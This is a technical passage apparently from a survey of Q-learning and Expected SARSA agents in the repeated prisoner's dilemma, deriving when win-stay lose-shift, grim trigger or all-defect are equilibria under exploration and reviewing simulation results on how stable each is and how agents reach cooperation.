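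Suppose that both agents play WSLS and the state is CC. The partner intends to cooperate and does so with probability 1 − e. Cooperating now earns (1 − e)R + eS on average, and defecting earns (1 − e)T + eP. The difference is

(1 − e)(R − T) + e(S − P)

This difference in current-round payoff is always negative, because defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. With the payoffs used here, it is −0.2 at every ε, because defecting adds 0.2 whether the partner cooperates or defects.

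The two moves affect later rounds only through whether they match. They match with probability 1 − e if the agent cooperates, and with probability e if it defects, because a match then requires the partner to tremble. Cooperating therefore raises the chance of a match by 1 − 2e, which is 1 − ε.

The remaining quantity is how much better it is to be in a state that follows a match than in one that follows a mismatch. After a match, the agent cooperates with a partner who intends to cooperate, and earns (1 − e)R + eS. After a mismatch, it defects against a partner who intends to defect, and earns (1 − e)P + eT. In both cases the moves will match again with probability 1 − e, so everything beyond that round has the same value and cancels. What is left is a difference of

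(1 − e)(R − P) − e(T − S)

Putting the parts together, the WSLS gap after mutual cooperation for a Q-learner is

(1 − e)(R − T) + e(S − P) + δ(1 − ε)[(1 − e)(R − P) − e(T − S)]

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is an equilibrium for Q-learners if, in every state, the action it prescribes has a higher Q-value than the alternative. WSLS prescribes cooperation after CC and DD, and the gap between the two Q-values is the same in both states. After CD or DC it prescribes defection, and the gap is larger by T − R + P − S. This amount is positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is enough to check that the gap after CC is positive.

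Bertrand and colleagues derive the same expression, with their ε in place of e. Meylahn and Schäfer also derive it. They include a factor of 1 − δ in their Q-values but omit it from the gaps they report, so those gaps can be compared directly with the ones here.

Take δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, so that e = 0.05:

- payoff now: 0.76 for cooperating and 0.96 for defecting, a difference of −0.20
- increase in the chance of a match: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90
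- advantage of a match over a mismatch: 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52
- gap: −0.20 + 0.8 × 0.90 × 0.52 = 0.17

Without exploration the gap would be −0.20 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.28. Exploration shrinks it in two ways. First, the agent's choice has less influence on whether the moves match, because a partner's tremble can break a match or create one. Second, a match is worth less, because a partner's tremble lowers a cooperating agent's payoff by R − S and raises a punishing agent's payoff by T − P.

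The complete set of values at these settings is useful for checking a trained agent:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DD | 3.70 | 3.52 | 0.17 |
| CD or DC | 2.60 | 3.18 | 0.57 |

After two Q-learners have played WSLS for a long time, their Q-values should fluctuate around these numbers. After CC, the better action's Q-value is only about 5% higher than the other's, so a fairly small error in either value could reverse their order.

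At ε = 0.2 the gap falls to 0.08, and it reaches zero near ε = 0.30. Beyond that, the best reply to a WSLS partner is to always defect, collecting T whenever the partner tries to restore cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues use a convention in which the limit of 0.30 would be 0.15. They require only that exploration be "small enough", but the limit can be calculated from the formula. In one of their examples, T − R and P − S are both 0.2, R − P is 1.6 and the discount factor is 0.6. With these values, WSLS remains an equilibrium up to ε = 0.51, or 0.26 in their convention.

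### Whose random moves count

Every e in the Q-learning formula is the partner's exploration rate. The agent's own rate doesn't appear because the update rule uses the maximum Q-value in the next state.

As a result, when two agents explore at different rates, the one that explores less can be the one that abandons WSLS. Let δ = 0.8, and suppose that agent 1 explores at ε = 0.4 and agent 2 not at all. Agent 1 has a perfectly reliable partner and a gap of 0.28. Agent 2 has an erratic partner and a gap of −0.07, so it learns to defect. WSLS is an equilibrium only if both gaps are positive, so the higher exploration rate decides the outcome. Someone trying to restore cooperation might easily adjust agent 2, because it is the one defecting, when the cause is agent 1's exploration.

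Expected SARSA, the rule that Barfuss and Meylahn analyse, does account for the agent's own trembles. This changes the advantage of a match over a mismatch, but not the immediate payoff or the effect on the chance of a match.

After a match both agents intend to cooperate, and after a mismatch both intend to defect. Either way, exactly one of them slips with probability 2e(1 − e), and the average payoff in that event is the same. The states differ only when neither slips or both do. After a match, the agent then earns R with probability (1 − e)² and P with probability e², while after a mismatch these two are swapped. The difference is [(1 − e)² − e²](R − P), which simplifies to (1 − ε)(R − P). The gap for Expected SARSA is therefore

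(1 − e)(R − T) + e(S − P) + δ(1 − ε)²(R − P)

Barfuss and Meylahn fix R = 1 and P = 0. Setting the gap above zero with those values and solving for δ gives their condition:

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

The condition also applies to other payoffs if we subtract P from each and divide the results by R − P. The payoffs used here become T = 4/3 and S = −1/3. Since these add up to 1, the term in ε drops out of the numerator, and the condition becomes δ > 1/[3(1 − ε)²].

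The Expected SARSA gap is always the larger of the two, by δ(1 − ε)e(T − R + P − S). At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 it is 0.19 instead of 0.17. An agent that foresees its own mistakes values cooperation more because of what those mistakes do to its payoff. A tremble after a match is a defection, which raises the agent's payoff a little in that round. A tremble after a mismatch is a cooperative move against a partner who is probably defecting, which lowers its payoff a little. Both trembles also do equal harm later by causing a mismatch, so that harm cancels out. Counting them therefore makes the states after a match look slightly better and the states after a mismatch slightly worse.

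Q-learning computes values for an agent that will never explore again, even though the learner will, while Expected SARSA computes values for an agent that keeps exploring at the same rate. At δ = 0.8, the Expected SARSA gap reaches zero near ε = 0.35, so for ε between 0.30 and 0.35, WSLS is an equilibrium for one kind of learner but not the other.

### How much exploration cooperation can bear

The table gives the ranges of ε in which each cooperative strategy is an equilibrium with the payoffs used here, when both agents have the same ε. The GT columns come from the same kind of calculation, described below.

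| δ | WSLS, Q-learning | WSLS, Expected SARSA | GT, Q-learning | GT, Expected SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.16 | below 0.18 | below 0.38 | below 0.41 |
| 0.8 | below 0.30 | below 0.35 | below 0.56 | below 0.60 |
| 0.99 | below 0.36 | below 0.42 | below 0.01, and 0.49 to 0.63 | below 0.02, and 0.31 to 0.66 |

Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.8 nearly doubles the maximum exploration rate at which Q-learners can sustain WSLS. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 makes the horizon 20 times as long but adds only 0.06 to that maximum, because WSLS punishes for a single round. A patient agent already gives that round nearly full weight, and more patience doesn't add rounds of punishment. A designer who finds the gap too small when δ is above 0.9 should therefore lower ε or change the payoffs.

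Often ε is fixed by other needs, and the question is what δ it requires. For Q-learners with these payoffs the answer is

δ > 0.2 / [(1 − ε)(0.6 − 0.8ε)]

The minimum discount factor for cooperation to be an equilibrium is 0.43 at ε = 0.1, 0.57 at ε = 0.2 and 0.79 at ε = 0.3. Above ε = 0.36 the minimum exceeds 1, so cooperation is not an equilibrium at any discount factor.

These limits apply to only one set of payoffs. For each of their two games, Barfuss and Meylahn plot the values of δ and ε at which each strategy is an equilibrium. WSLS is an equilibrium when δ is high and ε is low. By their formula, at δ = 0.99 it stops being an equilibrium once ε exceeds about 0.32 in the game with T = 1.5, and about 0.50 in the game with T = 1.25, where defecting on a cooperator gains half as much.

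AD is an equilibrium everywhere on both maps. An agent can't change the future behaviour of a partner who always defects, so only the current round counts, and in that round defecting is better. The gap is (1 − e)(P − S) + e(T − R) in every state, so it doesn't depend on δ. With the payoffs used here, it is 0.2 at every setting. The WSLS gap at δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 is slightly smaller. Meylahn and Schäfer derive a stricter condition for cooperation to dominate by comparing the two gaps. When ε = 1, both agents move entirely at random and AD is the only equilibrium, as Bertrand and colleagues note for two agents sharing a table.

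### Why grim trigger fails at intermediate exploration rates

Oddly, in the table's last row (δ = 0.99), GT is an equilibrium when agents explore very little or a great deal, but not at rates in between.

The weak point is the punishment. Two GT agents in mutual defection return to cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round. An agent that cooperates on purpose gives up 0.2, but there is a probability e that its partner trembles into cooperation at that moment, and then both are back in CC. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how much more CC is worth than the other states. For a Q-learner this difference is

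D = [(1 − e)(R − P) − e(T − S)] / [1 − δ(1 − e)]

GT is an equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- after CC, cooperating is better: δ(1 − e)D > (1 − e)(T − R) + e(P − S)
- in the other three states, defecting is better: δeD < (1 − e)(P − S) + e(T − R)

At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, D is 2.17. The chance of restoring cooperation is worth 0.8 × 0.05 × 2.17 = 0.09, less than the 0.2 the agent gives up by cooperating during punishment, so it keeps punishing. At δ = 0.99, the payoffs from restored cooperation are barely discounted, so D rises to 8.74 and the chance is worth 0.43. The agent now does better by cooperating throughout the punishment. Its best reply to a GT partner is therefore unconditional cooperation, so GT played by both agents is no longer an equilibrium.

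If ε is very small, the partner almost never trembles and the gamble isn't worth its cost. If ε is large, cooperation breaks down again so soon that restoring it is worth little. Between these extremes GT fails, provided that δ is high enough. With the payoffs used here, the second condition for Q-learners simplifies to

δ < 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 + 2ε)]

For Q-learners, this ceiling on δ is lowest at ε = 0.25, where it is 0.89, so GT does not fail at any intermediate ε when δ is below 0.89. For Expected SARSA the lowest ceiling is 0.96, so the choice of learning rule can matter a good deal. At δ = 0.95, GT fails between ε = 0.06 and 0.44 for Q-learners but at no intermediate ε for Expected SARSA learners.

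For small ε, the Q-learning ceiling on δ is close to 1 − ε, so GT fails roughly when the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is longer than 1/ε rounds. Geng and colleagues write that GT becomes unstable at large δ and small ε, whereas Barfuss and Meylahn place the instability at intermediate ε, from just above zero to about 0.4. Both can be right because GT fails as δ approaches 1 if ε is held at any small positive value, but survives at a fixed δ if ε is close enough to zero.

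The boundary is sharp enough to be visible in learning results. At δ = 0.99, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula puts the start of the unstable range at ε = 0.007 in the game with T = 1.5 and at 0.010 in the game with T = 1.25. In their noise-free learning calculations at ε = 0.01, agents learned GT in the game with T = 1.25 but not in the game with T = 1.5.

Cooperation falls little when GT stops being an equilibrium. GT is more likely to mislead when it remains an equilibrium at high exploration rates, because two agents playing it rarely both cooperate. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, for example, WSLS is no longer an equilibrium under either rule, and GT is the only one besides AD. Two agents playing GT would both cooperate in 10% of rounds, compared with 4% for two agents playing AD.

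## Which strategy lasts when exploration never stops

An equilibrium strategy is the best reply on average, but a learner acts on its stored values, which change with every payoff. If ε is constant, the learner keeps getting unexpected payoffs. If α is also constant, each of these moves a stored value as far as it would have at the start of training. At α = 0.1, the ten most recent estimates always make up about 65% of a stored value, so a run of unlucky payoffs can reverse a preference even after a hundred million rounds.

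Two Q-learners that never stop exploring keep moving between strategy pairs, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure occupation time, the share of rounds spent in each pair. They point out that how much high prices harm customers depends on how long the prices stay high as well as how high they are.

### How a few defections reverse a preference

Take two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) agents with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, and suppose they learned their Q-values without exploration. After mutual cooperation (CC), cooperating is worth 4.00 and defecting 3.72, a gap of 0.28. After a mismatch, defecting is worth 3.40. Now the partner defects at random while the agent cooperates:

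- new estimate: 0 + 0.8 × 3.40 = 2.72
- distance from the stored value: 2.72 − 4.00 = −1.28
- new value of cooperating after CC: 4.00 − 0.128 = 3.87

This defection cuts the gap from 0.28 to 0.15. A second soon afterwards would cut it to 0.04, and a third would make the agent prefer defection after CC. With α above about 0.22, a single defection would be enough to cause that switch.

Only the agent that cooperated is harmed. The partner's values don't change, because its stored value of 3.72 already accounts for receiving 1 and moving to a state worth 3.40.

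Repair is slow because each correction is calculated from the damaged value itself. While both agents cooperate, the new estimate is R plus δ times the stored value of cooperating after CC, so a low stored value produces a low estimate. Bertrand and colleagues show that each round of mutual cooperation closes only a fraction α(1 − δ) of the shortfall, which is 2% here.

The table shows how this depends on δ, again with α = 0.1 and values learned without exploration.

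| δ | Gap after CC | Loss from one defection | Defections in quick succession that reverse the preference | Rounds of cooperation to repair half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 3 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 3 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 4 | 693 |

Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.99 widens the gap by about 40% but makes repair 20 times slower. At ε = 0.1, a partner whose learned policy is to cooperate still defects about once in 20 rounds. At δ = 0.99, it would therefore defect about 35 more times before half the damage from its first defection was repaired.

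The gap between the values of cooperating and defecting after CC starts smaller if the agents learned with exploration on. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, these values average 3.70 for cooperating and 3.52 for defecting. One exploratory defection by the partner removes 0.12 of the 0.17 gap. A second makes the agent prefer to defect if it comes within the next seven rounds in which the agent cooperates after CC. Starting from the average values, a second defection comes soon enough after roughly 30% of defections.

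### Why a reversed preference may not end cooperation

Suppose the agents that learned without exploration make no random moves after the third defection. The injured agent now defects after CC but still cooperates after mutual defection (DD). Play therefore repeats a three-round cycle in which the injured agent defects on its partner, then both defect, then both cooperate. Each cycle lowers the partner's value of cooperating after CC by 0.10 to 0.13, and after three cycles the partner also prefers to defect after CC.

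Both agents now cooperate only after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift, and Meylahn and Schäfer call it anti-grim trigger. Under it, the agents alternate between CC and DD. Defecting after CC now gives a reward of only 0.2, because the partner defects too, so its value falls by about 0.04 each time. After two such rounds, it is below the value of cooperating, and both agents return to WSLS, 16 rounds after the last random defection.

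The agents recover because their stored values for cooperating stay high while they defect. For all-defect (AD) to last, the value of cooperating after DD must fall from about 4 to below 1, which is what constant defection is worth without exploration. If it stays above 1, repeated defection lowers the value of defecting until the agent tries cooperating again. At α = 0.1, a fall that large takes at least 14 updates to the value of cooperating after DD, most of them after failed attempts to restore cooperation. A pair can therefore leave WSLS often and still spend most of its time there, but further random moves can interrupt the recovery and prolong the breakdown.

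### What is proved about the long run

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the learning rate α is small enough, the learners return infinitely often to every strategy pair in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. All-defect always meets this condition. WSLS meets it wherever it is an equilibrium, so in those cases neither cooperation nor defection can be permanent.

The proof relies on random moves being able to produce any finite sequence of play. Whatever the agents' current Q-values, any given sequence of K rounds has a probability of at least e^(2K), where e is the tremble probability. In some of these sequences, each agent's partner appears to follow a particular fixed strategy. If such a sequence is long enough, a known error bound for Q-learning with constant α implies that each agent has a positive probability of learning the best reply to that strategy. This can happen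 from any starting point, so it keeps happening if play never ends.

The theorem shows that the learners will return, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how long they take. For K = 100 and e = 0.05, the guaranteed probability is about 10⁻²⁶⁰, but the learners can switch in far more likely ways, such as the three defections above. The proof also requires α to be below a limit, which is less than 10⁻⁷ in the running example at δ = 0.8. Practical learning rates are about a million times larger, so the proof doesn't cover them, although nothing suggests that learners with larger α would stop switching.

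Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the fraction of time spent in each pair approaches a fixed limit, and that this limit is the same for every starting point. Returning to a pair infinitely often does not guarantee this. A standard proof would require the process to satisfy a smoothness condition, and they say it is unclear whether it does.

Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, proved that for a single learner with a constant and sufficiently small α, the Q-values converge to a unique stationary distribution. The values keep fluctuating, but the probability of finding them in any given range stops changing, and the influence of the starting values decays exponentially. Averaging the values over time removes the fluctuations but leaves a bias roughly proportional to α.

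Their proof assumes that the agent chooses its moves by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what it has learned. Two ε-greedy learners break this assumption, because each agent's Q-values determine its own moves and therefore what the other agent experiences. Bertrand and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having both agents share one Q-table. They write that separate learners alternate between strategies, and leave the stationary distribution to future work.

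### Comparing the smallest gaps

Since nobody can yet calculate the occupation times, Meylahn and Schäfer offer a rule of thumb. To leave an equilibrium, an agent must reverse its preference in at least one state, which is most likely in the state with the smallest Q-value gap. They therefore compare the smallest gap under WSLS with the smallest gap under AD, and predict that the learners will spend more time in the equilibrium where this gap is larger. They leave out grim trigger because it doesn't sustain cooperation once agents explore.

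The WSLS gap is larger when

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

Without exploration this becomes δ(R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S). The discounted punishment δ(R − P) only had to exceed T − R for WSLS to be an equilibrium, but for WSLS to be more stable than AD, it must exceed T − R plus P − S, the amount an agent loses by cooperating with a defector. So S matters even at ε = 0. If S were −0.2 instead of 0 in the running example, WSLS would still be an equilibrium above δ = 0.33, but the δ above which it is more stable than AD would rise from 0.67 to 1, so no δ below 1 would be enough.

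With the original payoffs, the AD gap is 0.2 at every setting. The WSLS gap is the discounted benefit of matching the partner's move, minus 0.2. WSLS is an equilibrium when that benefit exceeds 0.2 and has the larger gap when it exceeds 0.4, so the critical δ is exactly double the equilibrium threshold. The same doubling occurs in every donation game.

| ε | WSLS is an equilibrium if δ is above | WSLS is more stable than AD if δ is above |
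|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | impossible |

At δ = 0.8, WSLS has the larger gap only if ε is below about 0.075, although it remains an equilibrium up to about 0.30. At ε = 0.1, for example, cooperation is an equilibrium, but the rule predicts that the agents will spend more time defecting than cooperating. Above ε = 0.16, no discount factor makes WSLS the more stable of the two.

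### How well the rule predicts simulated play

To test the rule, Meylahn and Schäfer first had to find settings where the initial Q-values stop affecting the results within a feasible time. They ran pairs of learners for 200 million rounds from ten sets of initial Q-values. Two sets were uniformly high or low, three matched the equilibria (AD, grim trigger and WSLS), and five were random. They accepted a setting if the occupation times of the main strategies differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs.

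Many settings failed because, when α and ε were small, some runs stayed near where they had started and others switched so rarely that 200 million rounds gave no reliable average. The minimum ε needed to pass grew roughly in proportion to δ/α, so halving the learning rate about doubled the exploration needed. The dividing line was already blurred at δ = 0.85.

They therefore tested the rule with α and ε at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and with δ between 0.55 and 0.85. They fixed T = 1 and S = 0 and varied R and P over a fine grid. This gave 13,680 settings with ten starts each. These settings include the running example's payoffs but not its limit of ε = 0.075 at δ = 0.8, because the lowest ε tested was 0.1.

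The simulations tracked five strategies, each played by both agents: AD, grim trigger, WSLS, unconditional cooperation and anti-grim trigger. Together, these accounted for 77% to 90% of rounds on average, depending on α and ε. Grim trigger was almost absent. Unconditional cooperation was common when R was close to T, even though it is never an equilibrium in this game. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator then gains very little, and small errors in the Q-values can outweigh this gain.

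Meylahn and Schäfer called a setting cooperative if WSLS, unconditional cooperation and anti-grim trigger together made up more than half of the time spent in the five strategies. They scored the rule's predictions with macro F1, which is the average of one score for cooperation and one for defection. Each score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual cases that were correctly predicted. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

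The rule scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at all nine combinations of α and ε. Shifting the predicted boundary in either direction along R, P or δ lowered the score. This is good evidence that the formula puts the boundary in roughly the right place, since a rule that only got the direction of each effect right could have scored higher with a shifted boundary. The match isn't exact, because at a given δ and ε the predicted boundary is a straight line in R and P, while the simulated one curves, especially at high δ.

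Two anti-grim-trigger agents count as cooperative here, however, although they cooperate in only half of their rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore repeated the test using the outcomes of the rounds instead of the strategies:

| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score of the rule |
|---|---|
| DD takes up less than 50% of rounds | about 0.95 |
| CC takes up at least 50% of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
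| CC takes up more than half of its share under constant WSLS | 0.7 to 0.9 |

So the rule accurately predicts when mutual defection stops dominating, but is much less accurate about when mutual cooperation takes over. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, the agents spend a considerable share of rounds in CD and DC, exploiting each other about equally often.

The 50% requirement for CC is also hard to meet when agents explore a lot. At ε = 0.2, two agents that always hold WSLS both cooperate in only 66% of rounds. A pair that split its time between WSLS and AD would need to hold WSLS about 75% of the time to reach 50%. The third definition allows for this, so the rule does better on it.

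### What the rule leaves out

The formula does not include α or account for how strongly the Q-values fluctuate. Meylahn and Schäfer justify this by noting that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, but they acknowledge that the resulting fluctuations also depend on the payoffs.

In the running example, at δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, successive estimates of the preferred action's value have a standard deviation of 0.27 after CC under WSLS, compared with 0.17 under AD. Under WSLS, a partner's random defection lowers the estimated value of cooperating, whereas under AD, a partner's random cooperation raises the estimated value of defecting, because the defecting agent gets 1 instead of 0.2. Under AD, an agent sees cooperation succeed only when both agents cooperate at random in the same round, which happens on average once in 400 rounds.

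Geng and colleagues calculate the effect of noise for a much simpler case, a memoryless agent playing a copy of itself in a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even without repetition. When the noise is weak, the logarithm of the average time before the agent switches is proportional to

G² / (ασ²)

where G is the payoff gap and σ² measures the noise around that equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger G²/σ² takes up most of the time in the long run. Halving α doubles the logarithm, which roughly squares the waiting time in both equilibria.

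Nobody has derived such a formula for two separate agents with one round of memory. If a similar one holds for them, comparing gaps alone makes WSLS look more stable than it is, because WSLS has the larger fluctuations. But the rule also counts any reversed preference as an exit, which makes WSLS look less stable than it is, since the worked example shows that a pair can return to WSLS within 16 rounds. These two errors may partly cancel, which could help explain why such a crude comparison predicts so well.

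Schaefer had earlier found a boundary that does depend on α, by fitting it to simulations. The method starts from an evolutionary model in which players choose between grim trigger and constant defection, and compares the strength of the pull towards each. Cooperative strategies began to appear among the Q-learners when the ratio of the two pulls reached

δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε

where K(α) is a number that Schaefer estimated separately for each learning rate. More exploration therefore requires payoffs more favourable to cooperation, as in Meylahn and Schäfer's rule, and WSLS appeared at this boundary almost everywhere. But the formula depends on a fitted constant, and it predicts the strategies held at the end of a run, not the time spent in each.

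Those strategies still depended on the agents' starting Q-values. Schaefer's main simulations used high ones, and pairs that started with low ones ended up with cooperative strategies less often. This fits the later finding that even 200 million rounds can be too few when α and ε are small, as they were in Schaefer's runs.

The same problem limits Meylahn and Schäfer's rule at low exploration, where it predicts the most cooperation. When they set both α and ε to 0.05, the rule's score fell to 0.85, and at 0.025 it fell to 0.82. In both cases the rule missed about a third of either the cooperative or the defecting settings. At these rates, a pair's strategy can still depend on its initial Q-values after 200 million rounds.

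## Getting learners to reach cooperation

Two Q-learners may never find win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), even when it is their most stable equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learners reach that equilibrium. Its size depends on the learning rule as well as on the payoffs, the discount factor δ and the exploration rate ε.

### One game, three ways of updating

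Barfuss and Meylahn measured how often agents reach WSLS under three versions of the same learning rule, Expected SARSA with one round of memory.

In the simplest version, each agent knows the other's strategy exactly and immediately switches to the best reply. At most 4 of the 256 starting pairs of strategies (1.6%) lead to WSLS, whatever the payoffs, δ and ε, and one of those 4 is the pair in which both agents already play WSLS.

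The running example (δ = 0.8, ε = 0.1) shows how exact best replies destroy cooperation. Two tit-for-tat agents both switch to always cooperating, which is the best reply to tit-for-tat. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is always to defect, so on the second step both switch to all-defect (AD) and stay there. Two agents that cooperate only after mutual defection (DD) reach AD in one step. After DD, the partner will cooperate once and then defect whatever the agent does, so the agent does better to defect and earn 1 instead of 0.8. In both cases, each agent replies to a strategy that the other is abandoning at the same time.

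In the next version, the agents still know the exact averages but move their Q-values only a fraction α of the way towards them. This is the noise-free calculation in which at best 40 to 50% of starting points led to WSLS. It used δ = 0.99 and reached that share only when α and ε were both below about 0.1. When either rate was above 0.1, more than half of the starting points led to AD.

However, partial updating doesn't always favour WSLS. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the game in which agents also sometimes keep their old strategy by chance. Where grim trigger (GT) is an equilibrium, its basin covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points. A learning rate below 1 can enlarge that basin when δ is close to 1 and ε is close to 0, if the payoffs satisfy 3P + R > 2 on a scale where T = 1 and S = 0. The running example's payoffs give 3P + R =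 1.4, so this result doesn't cover them. For payoffs that meet the condition, slower learning could lead more pairs to GT, under which agents hardly cooperate once they explore.

Real learners must estimate the averages from the rounds they play. To vary the quality of these estimates, Barfuss and Meylahn had each agent keep its strategy fixed for a batch of K rounds, store the rewards and the states that followed, and then update from their averages. K = 1 is ordinary learning, and an infinite K would be the averaged version. They used δ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, with K = 4,096 in the game with T = 1.5 and K = 2,048 in the game with T = 1.25. More than 80% of 1,000 pairs with random starting values learned WSLS.

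| What agents know about each other | How they update | Share reaching WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strategy | Switch fully to the best reply | At most 1.6% |
| Exact strategy | Move values part of the way | 40–50% at best |
| A sample of rounds | Move values part of the way | Over 80% |

The true difference between the last two rows is, if anything, probably larger than the table shows. The 40 to 50% comes from the best settings for averaged learning, but the batch runs used α = 0.3, where most pairs using averaged learning end up at AD.

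The batch learners took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, compared with a million for ordinary learning. This is surprising, since 100,000 rounds allow only 24 to 49 updates at these batch sizes. But the ordinary run that Barfuss and Meylahn plot used ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, so some of the speed-up may come from the batch learners' higher rates rather than batching. Barfuss and Meylahn also suggest that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between two learners in 1996 because the runs were too short and the agents explored too little.

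### Sampling noise and exploration

Barfuss and Meylahn credit the jump to over 80% to "intrinsic fluctuations", by which they mean sampling noise, the error in what an agent learns from a limited number of rounds. Averaged learning removes this noise but keeps exploration, since the agents still make random moves and the averages account for them. Exploration alone therefore got at most half of the pairs to WSLS.

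The payoffs are fixed and each agent has one preferred action per state, so trembles are the only source of randomness within a batch. Lowering ε therefore changes both exploration and noise. A designer who wants to change only the noise can alter the batch size or α.

Even with batches of 4,096 rounds, an agent's estimates are quite noisy. At ε = 0.1, an agent in a WSLS pair defects after mutual cooperation (CC) about 170 times per batch, but it cooperates only about 10 times after its partner defects on it. In an AD pair, an agent cooperates after CC about once every two batches. Estimates based on so few cases can be far off, so a pair can leave AD in a way that isn't possible under averaged learning.

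It also lets pairs leave WSLS, so there must be a reason they collect there. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that WSLS withstands the noise better. In their simulations, the share of pairs holding WSLS kept rising, while the shares holding AD and GT rose at first and then fell. Meylahn and Schäfer later proposed comparing smallest gaps, which also supports this explanation. Under the gap formula for Expected SARSA, WSLS has a gap of 0.32 against 0.22 for AD in the game with T = 1.5, and 0.55 against 0.25 in the other game. GT isn't an equilibrium at these settings.

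### Exploration helps before it harms

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the batch simulations with K between 1,000 and 10,000 and a range of α and ε values. They recorded how many pairs held WSLS after two million rounds and how long it took for 40% of pairs to hold it. At many settings, nearly all pairs ended with WSLS.

ε = 0.3 gave little cooperation. ε = 0.03 was consistently slower than intermediate rates. Larger α made learning faster but in some cases reduced the final level. The combinations that did well on both counts had α and ε at 0.1 or 0.2 and batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds, although batch size had no consistent effect over the whole range.

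The slowness at low ε is to be expected, because defectors rarely see cooperation succeed. For an agent in an AD pair to try cooperating after CC, both agents must tremble in the same round, and then the agent must tremble again in the next. This happens about once in 8,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 and once in 300,000 at ε = 0.03, which gives the agent about 250 and 7 such trials, respectively, in two million rounds.

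Despite the failure at ε = 0.3, WSLS is still an equilibrium at that rate in both games when δ = 0.99. But its gap has shrunk to 0.03 in the game with T = 1.5 and to 0.24 in the other, while AD's gap is 0.25 in both. Comparing gaps is only a rough guide for batch learners, however. At ε = 0.2, AD has the larger gap in the game with T = 1.5 (0.23 against 0.16), yet Barfuss and Meylahn list ε = 0.2 among the rates that work well.

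Exploration can let more starting policies lead to cooperation, even without sampling noise. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' moves also change their environment. With weak exploration, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation, and agents with a strong initial preference for defecting never learned to cooperate. With intermediate exploration, every starting policy that gave both moves some chance led to cooperation. The changing environment gives players an extra reason to cooperate, so these figures don't apply to the ordinary repeated game, but in both games exploration helps agents that are stuck defecting.

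### Starting values that lead out of defection

Bertrand and colleagues prove that suitable starting values can lead a pair out of always defecting (AD) without exploration. Their proof relies on self-play, in which both agents act from one shared Q-table. The agents therefore always make the same move, so they either both cooperate (CC) or both defect (DD), and neither can exploit the other.

The agents start by defecting in every state, and the values for cooperating must be high enough that they eventually try it. In the running example at δ = 0.8, constant mutual defection is worth 1 and constant mutual cooperation is worth 4. A pair that alternates between DD and CC values defecting after CC at 2.33. The conditions that Bertrand and colleagues set then come to this:

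- the value of cooperating after DD starts between 1 and 2.33
- the value of cooperating after CC starts between 2.33 and 4, and above the value of defecting after DD

Suppose that after DD the stored values are 2.0 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, and that after CC they are 3.0 and 3.5. With α = 0.1, the update rule gives the following path.

| Rounds | Strategy | Outcomes | What changes |
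|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | All-defect | DD every round | Defecting after DD falls from 2.50 to 1.98 |
| 22–31 | Lose-shift | CC and DD in turn | Defecting after CC falls from 3.50 to 2.93 |
| 32 onwards | WSLS | CC every round | Cooperating after CC rises from 3.00 towards 4 |

In the first phase, the agents' estimate of the value of mutual defection falls. Once it drops below 2.0, they cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, which is the lose-shift strategy. Their estimate of the value of defecting after CC then falls too, and once it drops below 3.0, they keep cooperating. A lose-shift pair playing exact best replies would have gone straight back to AD. These agents never learn that they could exploit each other, because they share a table and so switch actions in the same round.

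If the initial value of cooperating after DD were below 1, the agents would defect forever. This happens when the Q-table is filled with zeros, a common default. If the initial value of cooperating after CC were below 2.33, they would alternate between CC and DD forever. Bertrand and colleagues call suitable initial values "optimistic", but they are optimistic only relative to the value of defection, since the initial values of cooperating in these two states must not exceed the true value of steady cooperation.

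They also suggest training the agents first on completely random play when a designer can't set usable values directly. In the running example, this gives 3.0 for defecting and 2.8 for cooperating in every state. These values break the paper's own conditions, because 2.8 is above 2.33, but the update rule still takes the pair to WSLS in 18 rounds at α = 0.1. It also does so in the paper's own game, in 9 rounds. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

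*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports that starting values also change the learning path of agents with no memory, an effect that models tracking only the probabilities of the two moves do not capture.

### What the proofs guarantee

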